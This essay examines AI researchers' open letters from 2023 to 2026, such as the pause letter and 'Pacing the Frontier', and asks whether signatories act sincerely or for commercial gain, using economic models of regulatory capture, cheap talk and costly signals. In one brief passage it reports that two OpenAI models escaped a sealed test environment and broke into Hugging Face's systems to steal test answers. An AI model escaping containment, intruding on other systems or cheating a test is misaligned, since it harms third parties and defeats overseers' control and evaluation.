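# Open letters of concern by AI researchers, and how to read them given possible commercial motives

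## The letters since 2023 and the dispute over their motives

Since 2023, AI researchers and employees of AI companies have signed a series of open letters warning that the technology they build could do grave harm. One of the largest from inside the industry, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came out on 28 July 2026. In it, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several smaller companies asked the US government to support an international effort to create ways to slow AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies.

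This is an odd request for an industry to make, because the executives on the list set the pace they want help controlling. They cite competition as the reason not to slow down by themselves. Experts quoted by Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, argue that a company slowing alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals, so the labs want a neutral party that can verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules at the same time. The headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) refers to the same problem in game theory, where each player does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, yet both would rather hold back together than press on together.

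If that is the labs' situation, a worried employee would have good reason to sign a request to the government. An executive who wanted to look responsible while changing nothing would too, since the signatories did not ask any company to slow down now.

The timing doesn't settle the question of motive either. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. That was cause for alarm, but as Nolan also reports, the Trump administration had spent the previous two months restricting new models with few clear rules. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. A company in that position has a business reason to want predictable rules, whatever it thinks of the danger.

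### What an open letter is

An open letter is a public statement to a government, a company or the public, endorsed by named or anonymous people. Its signatories are the people whose endorsements the organisers have published. Scientists used open letters long before AI. In March 2023, Akhil (2023) pointed readers of the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* to the Franck Report and the Szilárd petition, two 1945 documents in which Manhattan Project scientists argued against using the atomic bomb on Japan without warning. Like the AI researchers, these scientists were warning about something they had helped to build, but none of them held shares in it.

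Two American nonprofits organised four of the eight letters in the table below. The Future of Life Institute, whose founder and chair is the physicist Max Tegmark, organised the first, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), usually known as the pause letter. The other nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, is based in San Francisco and works on large-scale risks from AI through research and advocacy, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. Current and former employees of AI companies signed the other four letters.

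A letter gives weaker evidence of opinion than a survey does. Survey researchers choose whom to ask, put the same questions to people who agree and people who disagree, and report how many said no. A letter's organisers publish only the names of people who signed, so nobody can tell from a list of 1,134 names how many colleagues read the text and declined, or never saw it.

Open letters are not always easy to distinguish from petitions, and Axios called *Pacing the Frontier* a petition. Petitioners usually rely on the number of signatures and accept anyone's, whereas the organisers of an open letter rely more on who signs. For the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute recruited well-known scientists and also let anyone sign through a web form.

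A company statement is different because it gives the company's position, and the company can be held to it. Employees who sign a letter normally speak for themselves, and the organisers of *Pacing the Frontier* said so in a notice above the signatories' comments. The endorsements by OpenAI and Anthropic made this distinction less clear, since the same text now had both personal and corporate backing. Some open letters have only corporate signatories. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes one that Microsoft coordinated that same July, in which 235 companies defended AI models that anyone can download.

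### Eight letters

The dates below are public release dates. The Future of Life Institute's website lists earlier dates for its two letters: 22 March 2023 for the pause letter, a week before Fortune (2023) reported it, and 22 September 2025 for the superintelligence statement.

| Date | Letter | Organisers or authors | What the signatories wanted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29 March 2023 | Pause letter | Future of Life Institute | A halt of at least six months to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
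| 30 May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk | Center for AI Safety | Global priority for reducing the risk of human extinction from AI |
| 4 June 2024 | Right to Warn | Current and former lab employees | Freedom for staff to speak about risks despite confidentiality agreements |
| September 2024 | Staff letter on SB 1047 | Current and former lab employees | The California governor's signature on a bill requiring safety plans for the largest models |
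| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Future of Life Institute | A ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public backs it |
| February 2026 | We Will Not Be Divided | Google and OpenAI employees | Refusal by both companies of Pentagon demands on surveillance and autonomous weapons |
| 28 July 2026 | Pacing the Frontier | Employees of frontier labs | US support for international tools to slow automated AI development |
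| 18 November 2026 | MisAnthropic Statement | Center for AI Safety | Public rejection of Anthropic's claim to be a safe AI company |

The argument about motives began in earnest with the second letter. The leaders of the big labs had not signed the pause letter, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had criticised it for lacking technical nuance. Two months later, as Fortune (2023) reported, Altman signed the Statement on AI Risk, along with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. The statement was a single sentence and did not mention a pause. Within days, newspaper critics suggested that the executives wanted good publicity or regulatory capture, meaning rules shaped to suit the regulated companies, for instance by burdening their smaller competitors.

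In 2024 the suspicion of commercial motives turned up inside a letter, with employees aiming it at their own industry. "AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight," wrote the signatories of Right to Warn, whom Barrabi (2024), in *DOOMSD(A.I.) ALERT*, quotes. There were only a few of them: eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, by the count in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

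We Will Not Be Divided also opposed a possible source of revenue for the signatories' employers. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Employees of both companies asked their leaders to support Anthropic, a competitor, instead. Almost 400 of the roughly 450 early signatures came from Google, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

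In November 2026, an open letter titled *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused Anthropic of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges. It was published the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, and *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported more than 1,000 signatories within a week. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that organised the letter, had also gathered Dario Amodei's signature for the Statement on AI Risk in 2023.

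### Frontier labs and the shares their staff hold

A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. These labs compete for a small pool of researchers, and a young company that cannot match an established one's cash pay can offer recruits part ownership. It often does this through stock options, which give an employee the right to buy shares later at a price agreed now. If the company grows, the employee keeps the difference between that price and what the shares are then worth.

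That difference can be very large. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, cites Anthropic's filing with the US stock market regulator, which shows that employees held about 1.8 billion options at an average price of $2.91, plus more than 1.1 billion other share awards. At $83 a share, an average option is worth about $80, and the options and awards together are worth roughly $235 billion.

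The $83 was the price per share at Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Before an IPO, employees can seldom sell their equity, and it has no daily market price. Anthropic held its IPO on 19 November 2026, less than four months after *Pacing the Frontier*. It offered 980 million shares and became the first major AI lab to list, with a market value of about $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

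*Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) put the average Anthropic employee's stake at more than $40 million. Early hires with $100 million or more raise that average a great deal. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 of around 5,300 employees hold more than $10 million, so the typical stake is probably closer to $10 million than to $40 million. The seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which weakens the link between the share price and their private wealth but still leaves them with fortunes. Employees at Google and Meta are in a somewhat different position, because they hold shares in companies that also make a great deal of money from advertising.

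Sums like these are a good reason to ask about motives, but you can't tell from them whether a signer stands to gain or lose. An Anthropic researcher with $10 million in shares who signed a letter would lose money if it led to a slowdown that hurt sales. The same researcher would gain if the letter led to rules that only rich labs could afford to follow, or persuaded customers that Anthropic was the responsible choice. Anyone who infers a motive from the shareholding alone is assuming one of these outcomes.

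### Recursive self-improvement

The main danger in the two latest letters is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. A model writes code and runs experiments for its successor, which then does the same work faster and better, so the time between generations shrinks. The worry is that it could become shorter than the time people need to test and understand a new system. Nolan describes misalignment as a second risk that makes this one worse. A misaligned system has goals or behaviour that differ from what its developers intended, perhaps in ways that show up only once it has more autonomy. If such a system designs its successor, it could pass the fault on.

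Part of the loop already exists. Willison says that Anthropic produces 80% of its code with its own coding tool, and that OpenAI used one of its models to cut the cost of running its services by 20%. People still direct this work, so it is some way short of the full loop, but it helps explain why a subject that was once speculation is now in a letter signed by lab executives.

Recursive self-improvement is also commercially attractive, since the first lab to automate its research may pull ahead of the others. *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement while pitching it to investors as a core advantage. Both the warning and the pitch can be sincere, since someone can think a technology is both dangerous and valuable. But an investor who hears that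 a company may soon build something powerful enough to escape human control also has a reason to think the company's technology will be valuable.

### The sincere and the strategic reading

On the sincere reading, signatories sign mainly because they believe the warning. They work with the most advanced systems and see the problems early, and they ask for outside help because their employers cannot safely stop alone. The blogger Zvi read *Pacing the Frontier* this way in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and became more hopeful about human survival, partly because so many lab employees were willing to sign.

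The strategic reading is that a letter mainly serves the commercial or political interests of its signatories or their employers. A rich lab may be able to afford new rules much more easily than a small rival, and a warning about a product's power also advertises the product. The Next Web noted that critics make this accusation about every safety letter from the big labs, but it presented the claim as an accusation, not a proven motive.

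Both readings can be true of one letter, because a thousand people sign for different reasons. An engineer with no say over company policy may be frightened, while an executive who signs the same letter may want to influence a regulator. Both readings can also be true of one person. Suppose a researcher believes that advanced AI is dangerous and that a careful company should therefore reach it first, works for the company that seems most careful, and owns shares in it. The researcher then has both a sincere and a financial reason to sign, and may not be able to tell which one led to the signature. To tell the two motives apart, an observer needs cases in which they would lead to different behaviour, such as when signing puts the signatory's own job or shares at risk.

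## What a signature can and cannot show

People who argue about the AI letters tend to confuse three questions: whether a signatory believes the warning, whether the warning is true, and whether the signatory would gain if the government granted the request. Any combination of answers is possible. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the neural networks behind today's AI and signed the Statement on AI Risk, could be sincere about extinction and still be wrong. An executive could sign for the publicity and happen to be right. A rule that makes a lab richer might also be the one a disinterested government would choose. Hygiene laws, for example, keep people from drinking bad milk even though they probably suit large dairies better than small ones.

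A signature is mostly evidence of what the signatory believes. It is also some evidence that the concern is justified, because fear among people who work with a technology every day counts for something. It shows almost nothing about who would gain from what the letter asks for. A reader can learn more about that from the request itself and from how the signatory's employer makes money.

A motive matters most when readers have to take someone's word. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the experiments happen inside the companies, so it is reasonable to ask what the employees who signed gain by saying it. The letter also argues that no company can realistically slow down alone, so governments should help build the tools for slowing down together. Readers can assess that argument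 without trusting the signatories. A critic can dispute the premise or the inference, and the signatories' motives don't affect whether the criticism is sound. The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist who covers AI and capitalism, makes the same point that "conflicts alone aren't discrediting".

The critics have stakes too. When Yann LeCun accused rival labs of wanting rules against models that anyone can download, he was chief AI scientist at Meta, which released such models. David Sacks, who made the same accusation from the White House, is a venture capitalist. Reid Hoffman, who defended Anthropic against Sacks as "one of the good guys", is a partner at a firm that has invested in Anthropic, as Fortune (2025) reported. Disqualifying everyone with a stake would leave very few people in the debate.

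How much to discount a signatory's warning depends on whether they would have given it even if it were false, which depends on how the warning is supposed to help them commercially. Critics have offered at least four accounts, which are not entirely consistent. For example, a lab that wants strict licensing needs the government to act, while a lab that wants to distract people from the harm its products do today would rather the government left those products alone.

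### Regulatory capture

The most common accusation is that labs spread fear to get rules that hurt their competitors. George Stigler set out the theory behind it in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries often seek out regulation and that it usually benefits them. A government can subsidise a company, keep new firms out of its market or hold back a substitute product. Voters put up with this because each of them loses only a little, while the few firms that gain have a strong reason to organise. One of his tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, and where railway freight travelled too far for trucks to be serious competition.

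A company can profit from a rule that it has to obey too. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains how. A rule that raises everyone's costs also raises the market price, and a company gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost. Suppose a rule adds $1 to a large firm's cost per unit and $5 to its small rivals' costs, and the price goes up by $3. The large firm makes $2 more on each unit it sells, and it may sell more of them. Unlike a price war, this doesn't require the firm to lose money first or its rivals to go bankrupt.

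Safety rules for AI could easily work this way, because much of the cost of complying is fixed. If an audit costs $10 million (an invented figure), that is 0.1% of revenue for a lab with $10 billion in revenue and 50% for a start-up with $20 million.

In October 2023, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, told an Australian newspaper that some large companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction." Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) reports that Ng also called the fear a weapon for lobbyists. At about the same time, LeCun said the heads of the leading labs were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry", as quoted by Futurism. When Anthropic reported in 2025 that attackers had used AI to run a cyberattack with almost no human oversight, LeCun accused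 companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to shut out open models, according to The Decoder. In a 2026 speech to a United Nations conference, transcribed in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), LeCun again described the fears as overblown and a threat to open-source AI.

In October 2025, Sacks replied to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, writing that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Sacks repeated the accusation in August 2026.

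Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that labs with closed models stand to benefit commercially from greater scrutiny of open ones. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues for the same scrutiny on safety grounds, because a developer that has released a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) can no longer cut off a user or repair a safeguard. That is true regardless of the speaker's commercial interest, though it doesn't settle how strict the rules should be.

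Companies behind the leaders can also gain. Diomidis Spinellis's *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* pointed out that the 2023 pause letter's limit on anything more powerful than GPT-4 applied mainly to OpenAI and would have given everyone else six months to catch up. Several signatories worked for companies that could have used the time. Elon Musk, the most famous of them, launched a rival lab, xAI, that July.

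That August, Amodei answered such accusations in a long post, which Kahn (2026) describes in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. He was replying to the investor Gavin Baker, who had said on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts that Anthropic wanted only itself and the US government to decide who could use the most powerful AI. Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage, and that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget. This is a good answer where small rivals are concerned, because Salop and Scheffman's mechanism depends on raising rivals' costs, and an exempt company's costs don't rise. But the mechanism still works against a company just above the threshold, or one that needs to grow past it to compete at all, and those are the rivals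 a frontier lab has most reason to fear.

In the argument that followed the post, Sacks wrote that a federal AI agency would be "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn, replying to Sacks, conceded some of Stigler's point. Restaurants in San Francisco have to follow food safety and labour rules, and big chains probably find this easier than family businesses do. But the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and its diners are better off with the rules. So a rule can favour large companies somewhat and still be worth having, and the argument should be about how much it favours them and how much harm it prevents.

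Hinton replied to Ng, "I left Google so that I could speak freely about the existential threat." That is good evidence that he was sincere. But LeCun's version of the accusation could be true even if Hinton was sincere. He accused Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, of "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to protect their business by banning open research and open models.

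Economists call this situation "bootleggers and Baptists", after the title of a 1983 article by Bruce Yandle, who drew on his time as a government economist. His example was the American laws against selling alcohol. Baptists supported them because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, earned more when legal shops had to close, according to the Independent Institute's summary. The two groups never had to meet. A politician could please both with one vote and give only the Baptists' reasons in public.

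In a passage that Cafe Hayek (2025) reproduces, Yandle wrote that industry and labour want "protection from competition, from technological change, and from losses" from regulators. A carefully written rule, he thought, can provide this while giving citizens "the impression that the only goal is to serve the public interest."

If Yandle is right, an AI letter may have both sincere and profit-seeking supporters, so finding one kind is no reason to stop looking for the other. Regulatory capture works better with sincere supporters, so a thousand frightened engineers don't rule it out. Nor were the bootleggers' profits evidence that drinking was harmless. The AI case is also messier than Yandle's, because a worried researcher who owns shares is both Baptist and bootlegger. It helps to look at the details of a proposed rule, because Baptists mainly wanted the shops shut, while bootleggers would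 have cared a great deal about which shops, on which days, and who checked.

### Hype, distraction and reputation

A warning can also benefit a company by advertising its product. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* quotes the 2021 essay in which Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype". Vinsel was writing about critics of technology who believe companies' boasts about what a product can do and then warn about the consequences, repeating the sales pitch while meaning to attack the company. People have since applied the idea to warnings by the companies themselves, where the accusation is harsher because the company would know what it was doing. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, wrote in 2023 that Big Tech was using the idea of existential risk "to promote their products/shore up their position", as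 Business Insider reported.

Few heads of large technology companies call AI an existential risk, though one would expect more of them to do so if it were a good way to sell technology. In late 2024, when nine of the ten most valuable companies in the world were technology firms, the Obsolete Newsletter found that Musk was the only current head of a Big Tech company who had explicitly called AI an existential risk. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving soon. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips and has perhaps gained more from the boom than anyone, compared the technology to a microwave oven. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the fear overhyped. The pattern has mostly held since. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed *Pacing the Frontier*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that the rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly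 filled with doom", according to The Next Web.

This is decent evidence against hype as an industry-wide strategy, but weaker evidence about particular companies. A young lab may need to convince investors that it is building something world-changing, while a giant with steady profits doesn't. The newsletter's history of Sam Altman shows the difficulty. In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By late 2023, when OpenAI was rich and famous, he was saying that he didn't think everyone would go extinct. A commenter replied that Altman looked just like someone who had used the fear to attract money and support, then dropped it when safety became expensive. The journalist largely accepted that this could have happened at least once, but guessed that Altman meant what he said in 2015.

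Some investors now think the warnings are bad for business. In the podcast remarks that prompted Amodei's post, Baker also criticised Amodei for turning the public against AI. Baker worried that the hostility was making business difficult for AI companies, and it had already contributed to opposition to new data centres, as Kahn reports. Amodei denied that warnings were the main cause and blamed "a crisis of trust". If Baker is right, the harm from a lab's warnings falls partly on its competitors, so the lab could still gain on balance. But Baker's complaint is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the hype theory, in which fear is good for business.

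The third account is about attention. In a 2021 paper usually known as "Stochastic Parrots", Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell criticised large language models for the harm they do. The organisers of the pause letter cited the paper in support. Within days, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, writing, "It is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse." They named three present harms that the letter left out: companies exploiting workers and taking data to build their products, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" moves the blame from the people who build a system to the system itself.

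Mitchell told Reuters that the letter set out a narrative "that benefits the supporters of FLI", the Future of Life Institute. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* notes that Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute. But Mitchell and her *Stochastic Parrots* co-authors mainly blamed longtermism rather than greed. Longtermism is the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions, and people hold it sincerely. So someone can accept both that the signatories believe what they say and that their letter is a distraction, which helps companies that would rather not discuss wages or copyright, though those companies didn't ask for it.

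Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, replied to this kind of criticism in 2023 that societies can manage several risks at once. The Stochastic Parrots authors agreed with some of the pause letter's proposals, including watermarks to identify synthetic media, so the two lists of demands partly overlapped. Researchers have tested in experiments whether the dramatic warnings crowd out concern about present harms.

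Finally, signing may improve the reputation of a lab or a person. Many researchers worry about AI, so a lab that seems careful can recruit them more easily. It may also reassure a bank or hospital choosing a supplier. *The MisAnthropic Statement* makes roughly this accusation when it refers to "safety branding". The equivalent accusation against individuals is virtue signalling, and some of the people who made it in July 2026 worked in the industry, including at Google DeepMind. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists a complaint by Samira Khan that the signatories were signalling moral superiority without understanding the problem or doing anything about it. The newsletter adds that an open letter's power comes entirely from showing off who signed it.

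This account has two problems. First, the same newsletter expected the letter to make the public angrier with the industry, because "competitive pressure" sounds to outsiders like being unwilling to give up money. Second, of the 1,134 people on the list for *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July, 267 signed anonymously. An anonymous signature can help the employer's image, since the list shows where each person works, but not the signatory's.

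A lab that attracts staff by looking careful will end up employing many people who are worried about AI. When they sign a letter, they will mean it, even if the lab chose that image for commercial reasons.

### Cheap talk

All four accounts assume that a speaker gives up very little by issuing a warning. Economists call such a message cheap talk. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) defines it as a message that has no direct effect on anyone's payoff, so it matters only if the listener reacts to it. Every cheap-talk model has a "babbling equilibrium", in which the speaker's words carry no information and the listener sensibly ignores them. In some models, no equilibrium is more informative. If the speaker wants the same action whatever the facts are, the listener learns nothing from the recommendation. That would be true of a lab that wants AI licensing regardless of the facts.

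Often, though, the speaker and listener want partly the same thing. Crawford and Sobel (1982) give the standard analysis of this case in *Strategic Information Transmission*. The speaker knows the facts and sends a message, and the listener then chooses an action that affects them both. They found that in equilibrium the speaker divides the possible facts into ranges and in effect reports only which range the truth falls in. Under certain further assumptions, the listener does better the closer the two parties' preferences are.

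To apply their simplest case to AI, let the danger be a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and suppose the government wants a response exactly as strong as the danger. A lab knows the danger but wants a response 0.1 stronger than the government would choose. The lab can't credibly report the exact number, because the government knows the lab would add 0.1 if it expected to be believed. But the lab can credibly send one of two vague messages, "low" for any danger below 0.3 and "high" for anything above. The government then responds with 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of each range. When the danger is exactly 0.3, the lab's ideal response is 0.4, halfway between the two. It therefore prefers the weaker response when the danger is below 0.3 and the stronger one when it is above, so it has no reason to lie. If the lab wanted a response stronger by 0.25 or more, no message it sent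 would tell the government anything about the danger.

So a listener can learn something from a biased speaker, but not much detail. The Statement on AI Risk is a single sentence, about as vague as a message can be while still being informative. This may simply be because vague texts are easier to sign, though the signers' bias could also explain it. Zvi thinks the wording of *Pacing the Frontier* is as ambiguous as possible on purpose, and approves.

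### Costly signals

Talk is more informative when people who don't mean it would have to give up more to say it than people who do. This condition comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which is about why employers pay more for educated workers. Spence imagined two groups of applicants whom an employer can't tell apart, one worth 1 to the employer and the other worth 2. Education adds nothing to their work in this example, but it comes more easily to the better workers, for whom y units cost y/2 rather than y.

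Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everybody else. A weaker worker who gets the education nets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 available without it. A stronger worker nets 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more. So only the stronger workers get educated, and the employer's belief is correct. In Spence's example this works for any requirement between 1 and 2. If the requirement is below 1, everyone meets it and the employer learns nothing, and if it is above 2, nobody meets it.

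The same holds for letters. If signing has no consequences for the signer, worried and unworried people can both do it. If it means certain dismissal, perhaps no one will. Between these extremes, a signature can separate the two groups, provided that signing is easier on balance for the worried. Losing a salary hurts both about equally, but a worried person also finds it painful to stay silent, and Spence explicitly counted psychic costs along with monetary ones. Fortune (2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 to warn that AI companies were gambling with lives. Few people would resign to give such a warning if they didn't believe it.

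Famous signatories are a slightly different case. Spence noted that prominent people who appear in a market repeatedly have a reputation for reliability to protect, and that this can substitute for a direct signaling cost. A well-known scientist who signs a false alarm may find that people ignore the next one. But this only deters false alarms if they can be shown to be false within a reasonable time, which is very hard with a claim like "AI might cause human extinction."

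### How far one signature should move a reader

Bayes' rule is a way to put numbers on this. The new odds that a signatory is worried equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the share of worried people who would sign divided by the share of unworried people who would. The figures below are invented to show how the rule works, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, half of them worried about AI. Its management endorses an open letter, and 30% of the worried employees and 20% of the unworried ones sign it. The likelihood ratio is 30/20 = 1.5. Of the 250 signatories, 150 are worried, so seeing an employee's name on the letter should raise a reader's estimate of the probability that the employee is worried only slightly, from 50% to 60%.

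Now suppose that people could lose their jobs for signing, and that only 5% of the worried and 0.2% of the unworried sign, a ratio of 25. Of the 26 signatories, 25 are worried, so the reader's confidence that a given signatory is worried should rise from 50% to about 96%. A name on this shorter list is much stronger evidence of worry than a name on the endorsed letter. The difference comes from the ratio, not the number of signatories. If only 3% of the worried and 2% of the unworried had signed the endorsed letter, its ratio would still be 1.5.

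In the risky case of the example, 95% of the worried employees don't sign, and neither do 99.8% of the others, so a missing name barely changes the odds that an employee is worried. A critic is therefore wrong to conclude that most employees of a lab are not worried just because most did not sign.

Signing *Pacing the Frontier* seems to have carried little risk for at least some signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the text, and according to Axios, Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Employees of either company who signed were therefore agreeing with their employer. Meta employees who signed were agreeing with their chief scientist but contradicting their chief executive, which was presumably harder. If so, a Meta employee's signature is stronger evidence of concern than an Anthropic employee's. How much stronger is a guess, since people may have signed before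 they knew what their employers would say.

None of this shows whether AI is dangerous. A ratio of 25 is strong evidence that someone is worried, but people have given up their jobs for mistaken beliefs.

### Why 533 colleagues are not 533 witnesses

A large number of signatures, which readers often take as evidence that the signers' belief is true, would be strong evidence if the signers had made up their minds independently. Colleagues don't, because they see the same internal results, listen to the same executives and hold the same company's shares. They may also have taken the job because they already agreed about the risks.

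Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview many people in one village, and they correct for it with the formula

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the number of people and r is the average correlation between any two of them. The formula comes from asking how many independent people would give an average as precise as the one from n correlated people. At r = 0 everyone counts in full, and at r = 1 the whole group counts as one person.

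Of the first 1,134 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, 533 were from Anthropic, more than from any other company. Assuming a correlation of 0.1 between them, which is not especially high, the effective number of independent signatories is 533 / (1 + 532 × 0.1) = 533 / 54.2, or about 10. At r = 0.01 it would be 84, and at r = 0.5 only 2. The effective number cannot exceed 1/r, however long the list gets. At r = 0.1, another 5,000 signatures from Anthropic would raise it by less than 0.2.

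Signatures from other companies add far more. The list had 330 people from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. If r = 0.1 within each company and there is no correlation between companies, Meta's 62 signatures are worth almost 9 independent ones, nearly as many as Anthropic's 533. The four companies together are worth about 38. That total is certainly too high, because AI researchers change employers often and read the same papers. But it suggests that readers should care more about how many different places the signatures come from than how many there are. Signatures from people outside the industry would add even more, because those people have different information and incentives.

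If the signatories all got their worry from the same few experiments, a large number of signatures is weaker evidence that the warning is true. But if all 533 Anthropic signatories are sincere, then 533 people at Anthropic are worried, which matters to anyone who wants to know what the staff of these companies think.

### What to look for

The table lists what one would expect to find if each reading were the main explanation for a letter. Some of this evidence does little to distinguish the readings. Under all four strategic accounts, one would expect signers to sacrifice little, but plenty of sincere people also sign letters that require little sacrifice, so only a signature that required a large one is very informative. Lobbying records should distinguish the readings better, because a company that wants burdensome licensing will ask legislators for different things than a company that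 wants to be left alone. However, these records are evidence about companies, and an engineer's sincerity doesn't depend on what the employer's lobbyists do.

| Main explanation | Texts | Signatories | Personal costs | Company lobbying | Effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sincere belief | Specific dangers, and limits that would bind the signatories' own employers | People close to the systems, joined by many with no stake | Some people sign at real risk to jobs or shares | Support for binding rules, if management shares the belief | No particular commercial gain |
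| Regulatory capture | Rules with high fixed costs, or special burdens on open models | Mostly executives and staff of rich, closed labs | Low | For rules that hurt rivals more, against rules aimed at the largest labs | Smaller rivals lose ground |
| Hype | Emphasis on the product's power, with few practical remedies | Founders and companies that are raising money | Low | Little interest in the details of rules | Investors and customers value the technology more |
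| Distraction | Future catastrophe, with little on present harms | Companies facing lawsuits or rules over present harms | Low | Against rules on copyright, labour or bias | Public concern about present harms falls |
| Reputation | Broad principles that commit nobody to anything | Prominent people under their own names | Low | Public support for rules, private resistance | More job applicants and customers |

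## What the letters say and ask for

The four best-known letters give similar warnings but make very different requests. Their signatories asked first for a halt, then for the issue to be made a priority, then for a prohibition, and most recently for a set of tools. Any hype should show up in the warnings, and any regulatory capture mainly in the requests, because a company can't profit from a rule that no government adopts.

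### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute published the pause letter about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its factual claims are that AI systems were becoming competitive with people at general tasks, that labs were in an "out-of-control race" to build stronger ones, and that not even the developers could reliably control the results. The letter presents its most alarming ideas as questions, such as whether to develop "nonhuman minds" that might one day replace us, so a signatory could endorse it without predicting that such minds would replace us.

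The letter asked "all AI labs" to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify, and to use the time to write shared safety rules with independent experts. If the labs did not pause, it asked governments to step in. It also quoted OpenAI's own statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and replied, "That point is now."

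The pause was to last at least six months. The new rules had to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a standard that no lab knew how to meet. The organisers conceded in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the governance measures they wanted would take longer than the pause.

If the labs had agreed, OpenAI would have had to stop training a successor to GPT-4 but could have kept selling GPT-4, because the request didn't cover products already on the market. Rivals could have trained a model as good as GPT-4 but no better. So Spinellis was right that everyone else would have had time to catch up, but OpenAI would also have had six months in which nobody could overtake it. Three of the prominent signatories were research scientists at DeepMind, so they were asking their own employer not to train a model that might have beaten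 OpenAI's. Emad Mostaque and Connor Leahy signed as the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. The organisers said only "a very small pool of actors" could train such large models, and these two companies were probably outside it, so the pause would hardly have restricted them.

The limit was also unclear. The organisers suggested measuring a system's power by the total computation used to train it, but OpenAI had not published that figure for GPT-4, so a rival could not have known exactly when to stop.

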